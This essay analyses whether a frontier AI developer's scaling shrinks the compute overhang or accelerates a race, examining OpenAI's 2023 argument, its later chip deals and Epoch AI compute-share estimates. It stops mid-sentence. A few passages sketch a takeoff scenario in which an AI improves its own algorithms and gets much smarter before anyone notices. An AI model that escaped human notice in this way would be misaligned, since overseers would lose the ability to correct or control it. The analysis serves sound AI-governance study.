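# Does one AI company's scaling reduce the compute overhang, or feed the race?

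## What an overhang is, and what one developer must show

A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), but that a developer could quickly put to that use. Some AI companies and their defenders use this idea to argue for developing AI quickly. If powerful AI comes early, they reason, the chips to run it will be scarce, and it can improve only about as fast as factories make more. If it comes late, the chips may already be in data centers, and the same improvement could happen in one jump. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a version of this argument in 2023. Critics see it as a rationalization of commercial racing, which means developing faster, or with less care, because a competitor might get there first.

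The overhang argument is about all the world's chips. A single company that relies on it has to show more, because its rivals may use the same chips whether or not the company does.

### Compute, timelines and takeoff

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI, and specialized chips supply most of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it as a key input to AI development, along with data, algorithms and human capital. Developers use compute mainly to train models, which takes a very large number of chips, and to run the finished models for users, which takes far fewer chips per copy. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

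Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to develop very powerful AI. Takeoff, which may be slow or fast, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who make the overhang argument accept shorter timelines in exchange for a slower takeoff.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* presents the worry as a thought experiment. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, then lift the ban completely. Chip makers keep improving their hardware during the ban. Afterward, developers can train with far more compute than anyone could before it, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to their old trend. The author looked for a similar catch-up in the history of other technologies and found none.

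The jump depends on two conditions, according to *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. First, whatever held developers back has to end suddenly, or they have to find a way around it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been, rather than just resume at its old rate. AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and none. It doubts full catch-up partly because developers learn by doing, so a huge training run goes better for a team that did one a tenth the size a year earlier. Early AI also earns revenue, attracts investors and helps with research, and a world that paused would have had less of all that. AI Impacts calls the flat claim that slowing down is bad for safety because it creates an overhang "far too strong".

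Its concern about jumps is still justified. If two years of progress arrive all at once after a two-year standstill, researchers don't have time to study each new generation of models, as they would if the progress were gradual. Time is also more useful late in the process, when researchers have stronger models to examine and a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like.

### Three things people mean by "overhang"

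The term "compute overhang" has no agreed definition. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that its author asked friends what the term meant and got several different answers. The post advises people to define the term every time they use it, or else avoid it. Three meanings matter for the argument about a single company.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software for one. Owners could then divert their hardware to it, and the first such system would soon have a great many copies. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. The size of the overhang depends on which hardware counts as spare. According to *AI scaling*, a running collection of data by the research group Epoch AI,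 three frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) account for only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Other frontier developers, such as Google, use part of the rest. Little of it is likely to be switched off, because Epoch AI also estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. "Spare" hardware here therefore mostly means hardware that is in use for other work.

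**Room to scale up.** *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word to mean how quickly leading developers could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by using more compute for training. *Taboo compute overhang* proposed something close to this as the standard definition. This kind of overhang can be large even when no chips are idle. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow down by shifting compute toward customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on research into new capabilities, 19% on serving customers, and 7% idle. After the shift, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. The company could later reverse the shift and more than triple its compute for capabilities research without buying any chips. Holding back therefore increases this kind of overhang inside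 the company that does it.

**Room for better designs.** The first human-level AI will probably be inefficiently designed. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* used "overhang" for the gap between what people get from the compute that goes into that first system and what they would get from the same amount with better designs, found with the AI's help. The commenter traced this sense to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about takeoff as starting after human-level AI exists. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later described a takeoff that begins before that point, and part of the confusion over "overhang" comes from people having different takeoffs in mind.

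The gap in designs may matter more than the number of chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of recent AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and data. Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that as algorithms improve, each chip that escapes a limit on compute can do more. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but gives his own views, and he favors building the means to slow AI down. He lists overhangs among the ways such a slowdown could go wrong, because built-up progress might hit a society that has not adapted to it.

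A company can shrink one of these overhangs and enlarge another. If it trains a bigger model on spare chips, fewer spare chips remain, but its researchers may also learn how to get more from each chip, and that knowledge tends to spread. Suppose the company uses 50,000 of a million spare chips, and what its researchers learn doubles what each chip can do. The remaining 950,000 can then do as much as 1.9 million could before.

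*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), a column on technology strategy, uses "overhang" in another sense, for problems that rapid model improvement has created for the leading AI companies. It argues that slower improvement would ease them, whereas in the safety argument going fast is supposed to use up the overhang.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

A company that says its rivals would use the chips anyway is making an excuse familiar to moral philosophers. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist grants that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. This excuse is hard to dismiss for someone who, like Glover, judges actions mainly by their consequences. But it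 would also justify far too much, including working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do that job.

Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from a weaker one, that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. Troubled by conscience, they return the next week and each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has now noticeably harmed any villager, but every villager still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, a rule he called the principle of divisibility. By the same rule, a company that uses 1% of the world's compute cannot treat its part in speeding up AI as zero just because it is small. It would have to claim that others would have filled the gap.

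Even then, Glover thought, the side effects often decide the case. The scientist could have done useful work elsewhere. By accepting, he makes the field somewhat more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle might have discouraged a few of them. Some effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called these spirals and warned that they are easy to underrate because nobody can predict where one will start. He did not think side effects would always defeat the excuse, since a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job in prospect might have a fair case for accepting.

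MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned the same thought into a method for choosing a career. In his basic example, Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country, where she would save ten lives a week. Many people apply for such jobs, so if she declines, the charity will hire someone slightly less good who saves nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, is one life a week. Her replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if she did not, is nine-tenths.

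The weak point is the assumption that a replacement is waiting. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd (2015) took back part of what his own organization, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, had taught. He wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because no suitable substitute exists. 80,000 Hours now held that being confident a person makes little difference would require a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. Todd (2012) had also argued, in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, that the person who steps in leaves another post open, which someone else then fills, so the true effect of the first decision is the sum of the effects along the whole chain. Chip orders can form a similar chain, since a rival that takes over a canceled order may cancel one of its own.

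### The bookkeeping for one company

Applying the same reasoning to compute takes a little arithmetic, which is easiest for spare chips because we can count them. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

Let a developer put *U* units of compute to use in frontier AI. If it had held back, others would have used some share of that compute for the same purpose. That share is the offset rate, *r*. The developer's real addition to frontier use is then (1 − *r*)*U*, and the stock of spare compute falls by the same amount. But a large customer also causes building. Its orders give suppliers a reason to expand, and its success persuades investors and rivals to pay for data centers of their own. Let *g* be the part of this induced buildout that is not yet in frontier use. Then

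change in overhang = *g* − (1 − *r*)*U*

A developer's scaling reduces the overhang if the overhang is smaller than it would have been had the developer held back. The overhang may still grow every year because the whole industry is building.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100-equivalents (*U*), and its demand leads others to build 30,000 more that are not yet in frontier use (*g*). If rivals would otherwise have taken up a fifth of the developer's compute (*r* = 0.2), it has added 80,000 units to frontier use, and the overhang is 50,000 units smaller than it would have been (30,000 − 80,000). If rivals would have taken up nine-tenths (*r* = 0.9), it has added 10,000, and the overhang is 20,000 units larger (30,000 − 10,000). The overhang is unchanged when *r* = 1 − *g*/*U*, which is 0.7 in this example, and larger when *r* is above that.

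Both *r* and *g* are hard to observe. The size of *r* depends on whether chips, electricity or money is the scarcest input, and on how long rivals have to react; estimates for real companies vary. *r* could even be negative if rivals slowed down because the leader did. The feedback that AI Impacts describes, in which progress brings in revenue and investment that pay for further progress, belongs largely in *g*. Much of *g* also comes late because data centers take time to build, so a company may shrink the overhang in the year it switches its chips on and enlarge it two years later.

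### Less blame, less credit

Before counting any induced buildout, the developer reduces the stock of spare compute by (1 − *r*)*U*. It adds the same amount to the compute behind frontier AI today. A company therefore cannot use a large figure to claim credit for the reduction and a small one to answer critics who accuse it of acceleration.

If *r* is near 1, rivals would have done nearly all of the scaling anyway. The company then bears little blame for speeding things up, but it has also used up almost none of the overhang. Any buildout it caused still adds to the overhang, so on balance the company has probably made the overhang larger. "They would scale anyway" may be a good defense for the company, but it weakens the claim that the company's scaling makes a later jump less likely.

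If *r* is near 0, the company can reduce the overhang, provided that *g* is smaller than *U*, but it is fully responsible for the acceleration and can't defend itself by pointing to what rivals would have done. To defend scaling, it would have to show that faster progress now does less harm than a jump later, which again depends on the two conditions from AI Impacts: a sudden end to restraint and a real ability to catch up. It would also have to show that smoother progress is worth more than the time lost.

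Between these extremes the company gets some of the credit and the same measure of the blame.

A developer has one other defense, which doesn't depend on the amount of compute. It can claim to change how people build AI. MacAskill gives an example with the same structure. Sophie takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company, where someone else would otherwise have done the same work, and because she cares about the climate she may manage to emit less carbon than that person would have. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. A frontier developer making this claim would point to its safety research, its testing and security, or its influence on rivals and on the law, which is the core of Anthropic's case for building at the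 frontier. The claim is strongest when *r* is near 1, because the chips would then be running anyway and the developer could change only how they are used. It doesn't need the overhang argument, and the evidence for it has to come from the company's conduct.

Glover had considered a similar plan and trusted it less. His weapons scientist might take the job intending to hold the research back by working as slowly as he could without being fired. Glover doubted that a person could keep up such a pretense in one part of life without it spreading to others. He also expected the scientist's protests against weapons research to carry less weight with people who knew where he worked.

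## OpenAI's 2023 argument for early scaling, and its chip buildout since

OpenAI made its version of the overhang argument in a single sentence, in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published the post on February 24, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The footnote is attached to Altman's claim that the upside of AGI is so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.

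*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, includes the footnote. Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff could be slow or fast. "Many of us", he wrote, thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment and for society to adapt.

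Altman was tentatively comparing possible futures for the whole world, and he didn't say that OpenAI's own scaling would shrink the overhang. But the footnote is part of OpenAI's plan for building AGI, and both critics and sympathizers read it as a reason for the company to move fast.

In the main text, OpenAI instead argued for gradual deployment. It planned to release a series of steadily more powerful systems so that people and institutions could get used to each one. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models, and it expected that slowing down "at critical junctures" would be important. These ideas fit poorly with the footnote, because if developers limit their training compute while factories keep making chips, the room to scale up grows. Altman could answer that developers would relax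 a shared limit in steps to avoid a sudden jump, but anyone who proposes slowing down today can give the same answer.

### What a single company has to assume

To get from the footnote to a defense of one company's scaling takes three more premises.

The argument depends on the stock of chips growing regardless of what the company does, since otherwise waiting would not be dangerous. If nobody invested in AI for twenty years while the price of compute halved every two and a half years, compute would become 256 times cheaper, and hardware that cost $7 trillion at the start would cost about $27 billion. Whoever then discovered how to build powerful AI could afford an enormous amount of compute. The premise is plausible for general-purpose computers, which people would buy anyway, but less so for AI chips, because chipmakers would make fewer if AI developers bought fewer.

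The company's own pace also has to change the world's pace, so the offset rate *r* has to be well below 1.

Finally, the company has to use compute without causing much more to be made, which means the induced buildout *g* has to be small.

One company can't easily satisfy all three. The second requires a company important enough to set the pace of a worldwide industry, but the other two require that chipmakers would produce the same number of chips without its orders. OpenAI might still satisfy all three for a year or two, while chip factories are running at their limit and can't increase output for any customer, but this becomes difficult over a longer period.

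The overhang may not have been small in 2023. A year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, roughly estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 model used about one two-thousandth of the world's computing capacity during six months of training. By his figures, a developer with enough money could have used far more of the existing hardware, so if powerful AI had arrived that year, it would have had a lot of room to scale up. Altman's claim makes more sense if it is about prices, meaning that a long delay would make compute so cheap that even a small group could run a powerful system.

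### The fuller case for going early

The most careful case for short timelines and a slow takeoff starts from the premise that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. The argument for going early is that this safer combination may not be possible, since a slow takeoff could become less likely the longer AI takes to arrive.

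One reason is coordination. In 2023 the frontier developers were a handful of Western companies, and most of them acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous. With time, more companies would catch up or split off from existing ones, commercial pressure would grow, and Chinese developers might reach the frontier. Any agreement to slow down would then need more companies to sign, including some less cautious ones. The developers were also easy to identify. Altman noted in the same footnote that AGI seemed to require so much compute that the world would know who was building it.

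The other reason is that the supply of compute could jump later because of a new computing technology or a sudden inflow of money. A government moratorium on large training runs would create an overhang directly. A leading company might therefore do better to use up whatever overhang exists now, even if that shortens timelines.

Giving up time before a takeoff to gain time during it makes sense only if the time during it is worth more. AI Impacts thinks it is for safety research, and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. If developers plan to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, the steps between generations have to be small.

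Whether a pause is a mistake depends on how much more time is worth during takeoff than before it. Suppose cheaper hardware and better algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and everyone stops both training and algorithm research for six months. Hardware keeps improving, so about three months' worth of progress is waiting when the pause ends. The world gains six months early and loses about three later, so the pause is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. If algorithms account for more of the progress, as in the estimate quoted in the previous section, the threshold rises to two and a half early months at 60% and five at 80%. Late months may be worth that much, but a defender of early scaling has to argue for it.

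The case has other weak points. Takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology, in which case a company can make AI arrive sooner but can't choose a slow takeoff. And even if short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest combination available, they may still be extremely dangerous, depending on how hard alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) turns out to be.

### Three objections

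Soon after Altman's post, Alexander compared it to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. In the statement, ExxonMobil says it has listened to the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased at first, then wonder why the company sees no reason to start now. Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI, which neither apologized for its past research nor planned to stop.

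Alexander granted that the comparison is partly unfair, because every bit of warming does some harm, while a weak chatbot may do none. But he argued that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous AI closer. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. He also pointed out that a company committed to gradual change would wait until society had adapted to one system before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

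Alexander took the overhang argument seriously and wrote his own version of it. He reasoned that people could probably cope with an AI somewhat smarter than they are, but perhaps not with one that is far smarter, so they should want a long interval between the two. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, later progress will depend on compute, which grows slowly and visibly. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers can't quickly find $1 billion for more. If researchers hold back, a moderately smart AI might find those improvements itself and get much smarter before anyone noticed.

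He still didn't believe the trade would be worthwhile. Leads over rivals, which another version of the argument relies on, had lasted only a few months. The alignment researchers he talked to already had more than enough to study. And the plan needed AI companies to start behaving responsibly later, when they would be more tempted to cash in.

Another objection is that a company that scales quickly makes it easier for a reckless developer to follow. An overhang is dangerous mainly because somebody might use it recklessly, and the argument justifies one company's fast scaling by imagining a developer who would scale up with little care as soon as the opportunity arose. But the company's success leads chipmakers to redesign their products around large models, its engineers work out how to connect thousands of chips, and its published results show which methods work. A latecomer would otherwise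 have had to solve these problems alone.

A defender can reply that a company that steps aside slows the field only slightly, because someone else, nearly as competent and perhaps less careful, will get the same chips. The defender might add that only rules that bind everyone would change this, and that such rules may be harder to achieve than alignment. This is a reasonable description of a competitive industry, but it assumes that *r* is close to 1, in which case the company can't also take credit for reducing the overhang.

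Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a companion piece to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which opposes building superhuman AI at all. Altman thanked Soares, among others, for reviewing a draft of the 2023 post. Their first point is that intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computers might still be smart enough to design better algorithms and chips. Soon afterward, a thousand AIs could be running on the same hardware, so scarce chips would do little to slow the takeoff. They see a lot of room for such gains, because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

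They also point out that when a very large training run ends, the chips it used can run a great many copies of the new model. Scaling up training therefore creates its own overhang on the day the model is finished. In practice, some of those chips would be used to serve paying customers or for the next training run, but their owner could decide otherwise.

Last, they argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because developers grow AI systems by training them, and nobody knows how to grow one that robustly cares about what its designers want. Training more systems as early as possible doesn't supply that knowledge. Altman does offer an answer in his post, where he writes that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The disagreement is about whether such work will produce a solution in time, and a gradual succession of new models helps only if it does.

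### The $7 trillion plan

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The day before, he had posted that the world needed more AI infrastructure "than people are currently planning to build", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*. He meant chip factories, energy and data centers, and he gave economic competitiveness as the reason.

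In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Altman's chip plans contradicted the previous year's footnote. A larger supply of compute would bring AGI sooner, he wrote, and would also make the takeoff faster, because developers would have more hardware to scale up the first AGI. Cheaper compute speeds up progress without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of AI. Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He wrote that he would like to hear about it if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs.

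Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. He thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's entire justification for its strategy, according to a passage a commenter quoted under *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Lovely's article. A company can't try to multiply investment in hardware and also claim that it must hurry because of an overhang, he wrote, and if it does, "we won't believe you". *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports Altman's retort that critics could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletter posts about why the effort would fail.

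Alexander's estimates may explain why Altman wanted so much. He calculated that if each GPT generation cost about thirty times as much as the last, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion. Even allowing for growth in the meantime, GPT-7 might need a third of the world's computers, so somebody would have to greatly expand chipmaking. Alexander preferred to let ordinary investment do this gradually, which he expected to take decades. Under the overhang argument, as Alexander understood it, AI could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, "which naturally grows pretty slowly". Altman now proposed to make that supply grow quickly, and people who had trusted OpenAI because of the argument felt betrayed.

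Altman's plan also had defenders, some of whom said that the chips would be built anyway. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's own statement, since he was asking for more chips than anyone planned to build. And if the chips would be built anyway, OpenAI would deserve no credit for reducing the overhang, which is also a problem with the earlier reply about rivals.

Another defense is that the danger comes from chips that pile up unused and then all switch to powerful AI at once. If every new chip goes straight into a working AI cluster, developers find problems as they scale, and no large reserve builds up. Chips designed for today's models may also be poorly suited to a radically different design.

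Critics replied that the relevant comparison is between OpenAI with the chip project and OpenAI without it, since OpenAI already existed and was doing well. The defenders instead compare Altman's plan with a world that neglects AI for decades while general-purpose chips become cheap. Compared with OpenAI without the project, the project would mean more chips for any later breakthrough to use. Critics also argued that not every kind of acceleration can slow takeoff. A slow takeoff needs a bottleneck between current AI and dangerous AI that takes a long time to clear. In the overhang argument, the bottleneck is the number of chips, so anyone who accepts that argument should want chip production to stay slow.

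Both sides are partly right because they are measuring different overhangs. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, 2 million of them in frontier use, and OpenAI causes suppliers to make another 3 million, which it uses entirely for frontier AI. The spare stock is still 8 million, as the defenders would expect. If somebody then finds a design that does the same work with a hundredth of the compute, it can spread to 13 million chips instead of 10 million, because chips in use can switch to it as easily as idle ones. Steady use therefore offers little protection against a sudden improvement in algorithms, and a larger total makes the jump bigger. Even by the defenders' measure, the new chips in this example left the overhang unchanged rather than reducing it.

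### From Stargate to Ohio

The $7 trillion fund never appeared, but OpenAI secured compute through a series of separate deals. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centers for OpenAI. Later that year it made agreements with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 gigawatts of capacity, nearly as much power as New York State needs at its summer peak. Nenni's *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion* reports an estimate from Citi analysts of about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $1.3 trillion in total. In October 2025 Altman put the total commitment at about 30 gigawatts, at a cost of $1.4 trillion over a number of years. He said he would like to do more, and eventually to add a gigawatt every week. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is harshly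 critical of OpenAI's finances, reports a goal of 250 gigawatts by 2033 at a cost of $10 trillion.

The largest new commitment of 2026 is at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has secured about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, the company announced on August 17 (OpenAI, 2026). According to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, the lease runs for 20 years, and SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the site and build a $33 billion power plant for it. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. Nvidia will supply the chips. It is also backing the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option covering most of the rest, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If OpenAI abandons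 the lease and nobody else wants it, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion.

OpenAI made more commitments in November. It promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported another 457 megawatts, this time of AMD chips, over six years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including $300 billion for Oracle under Stargate and $250 billion for Microsoft, and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The tally takes contracts at face value and counts the maximum for capped deals, so actual spending may be lower.

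These deals are the hardest to reconcile with the premise about induced buildout. If OpenAI had never signed, Nvidia might have made the chips for Ohio anyway and sold them to another frontier developer. In that case *r* is near 1, and OpenAI has reduced the overhang by almost nothing. Or nobody might have made them, in which case OpenAI is using compute that it caused to exist rather than spare compute. OpenAI's use of the chips reduces the overhang only if Nvidia would have made them anyway and sold them for other kinds of work. This is probably true of some of OpenAI's purchases, especially while chips are scarce and one customer's order comes at the expense of another's. It is much less plausible for a campus with its own new power plant, financed with the help of the company that sells the chips.

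The long construction time is also a problem, because OpenAI decided in 2026 on capacity that will arrive between 2028 and 2032, when better algorithms will probably get more out of each chip. The buildings and power lines will be there even if OpenAI has become more worried about safety by then, and Nvidia's guarantee gives Nvidia a strong reason to find another tenant. If OpenAI pauses training, as it briefly did in 2026, deliveries under its contracts can continue. OpenAI would then have more room to scale up after the pause, and a larger jump could follow.

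A defender of the buildout can point out that much of this capacity will serve customers, and that widespread use gives society the gradual experience of AI that Altman's post called for. The reasons he gave in 2024, competitiveness and a resilient supply chain, may also be good ones. But they are reasons to want more compute, whereas the footnote had presented a smaller compute overhang as an advantage.

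OpenAI does not seem to have answered Lovely's question. The closest thing to an answer is a later blog post, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, in which the company expected AGI to come from steady improvements and no longer from one dramatic breakthrough. If progress will be continuous, there is less need to hurry to prevent a jump. But OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the 2023 argument. Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* has a March 2026 copy of the original page, including a note OpenAI added on October 28, 2025. In the note, OpenAI warns only that the information about the company's structure is out of date.

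### What the inconsistency proves

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the buildout as proof that the overhang argument was an excuse, and as an example of AI executives seizing on whatever argument lets them race ahead. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post had already said they would not be surprised if the argument was a rationalization of what Altman wanted to do anyway, but also called the reasoning "not completely crazy".

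Other explanations fit the same facts. In the discussion of Lovely's article, one commenter suggested that Altman thinks faster AI is morally good. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might accept some risk for benefits that would otherwise come too late for them, and still want a fair amount of safety work. Another commenter suggested that Altman wants OpenAI to have a large lead at the decisive moment, which its own special chips would help secure. Someone replied that Altman seemed to be proposing many new factories around the world, whose chips rivals could presumably buy too. A third commenter thought he may have used the overhang argument because it sounded right, without building a detailed model to guide his later decisions, in which case he was careless rather than dishonest. Alexander concluded that OpenAI cared about safety "only insofar as that's compatible with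 scaling up AI as fast as possible".

Evidence that Altman didn't act on the argument reflects on him, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is correct. If a long delay would lead to a sudden and dangerous jump, that remains true even if the person who said so was looking for an excuse. Another company could consistently make the same argument while buying no more chips than it needed to use up existing capacity.

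The argument supports a company's scaling only if the company doesn't cause much more compute to be made, and OpenAI has helped cause a great deal more to be made. Even if Altman sincerely believed the footnote and had excellent reasons for signing the contracts, the footnote would not justify what OpenAI has done since.

OpenAI's sincerity matters again here because the plan depends on its future behavior. It was asking others to accept faster progress now in exchange for restraint later, when it would have more to lose by holding back. OpenAI makes a promise of this kind in its charter, saying it would stop competing and help if another careful project came close to building AGI first. Alexander asked who would decide whether a project was careful enough, or close enough. He suggested that OpenAI publish firm triggers in advance, much as an oil company might legally bind itself to change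 course when warming passed 1.5 degrees.

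## How much of the world's AI compute one developer uses

The importance of OpenAI's sincerity depends on how much its scaling could have changed the overhang. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 11% of the AI compute running worldwide. That is a large share for one company, but the world had added that much compute in the previous five and a half weeks.

### Estimates for five developers

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time, and it reported that capacity in gigawatts of electric power, not in chips. Outsiders have to estimate the capacity of other developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five companies were using as of December 2025, both to develop their models and to run them for users.

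| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Sum of the five | 6.13 | | 38% |

The figure of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running. If it takes two, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises to 15%.

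Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the five estimates differ a good deal in quality. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's recent sales, and used the power that each model draws in a server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate.

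The figure for Anthropic depends on a guess by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, though cheaper chips or late growth could explain the gap. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million for Anthropic is believable.

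The compute used by Google's and Meta's AI labs is hard to estimate, mainly because each company divides its chips among several businesses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. For Meta, it assumes the frontier lab gets about half of the company's running chips, a split it calls "vibe-sy". The range for xAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centers in Memphis, Tennessee.

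This first release of the user estimates, from September 2026, stops at December 2025, and the shares have changed since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If its computing power quadrupled again, as it did in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled, OpenAI would end 2026 with about 14.5% of the total.

### What the other chips do

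That leaves nearly 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five frontier developers, and nobody has a full breakdown of them. Google and Meta use many of them to choose which advertisements, posts and videos people see. The recommendation system behind an Instagram feed is a large model with the same basic architecture as a chatbot. Smaller language-model companies use some of the rest, as do businesses that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other companies generate images and sound or work on biology and robotics. Part of this compute arguably counts as frontier use, because cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including it would raise the frontier share by up to about 5 percentage points.

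Most users of these chips don't own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. So when either developer gives up compute, the owner, which has many other customers, usually decides who gets it next.

If the overhang means hardware that owners could divert to powerful AI, the 10 million is best treated as an upper limit. Long-term contracts tie up much of that hardware. Meta would also need a very good reason to switch off its recommendation systems, because it would lose a lot of advertising revenue, but a system valuable enough to cause a takeoff might well be reason enough.

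### OpenAI's share in weeks of growth

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a share of the stock can be converted into time. If a developer uses a share *s*, everyone else's compute equals what the whole world had *t* years earlier, where

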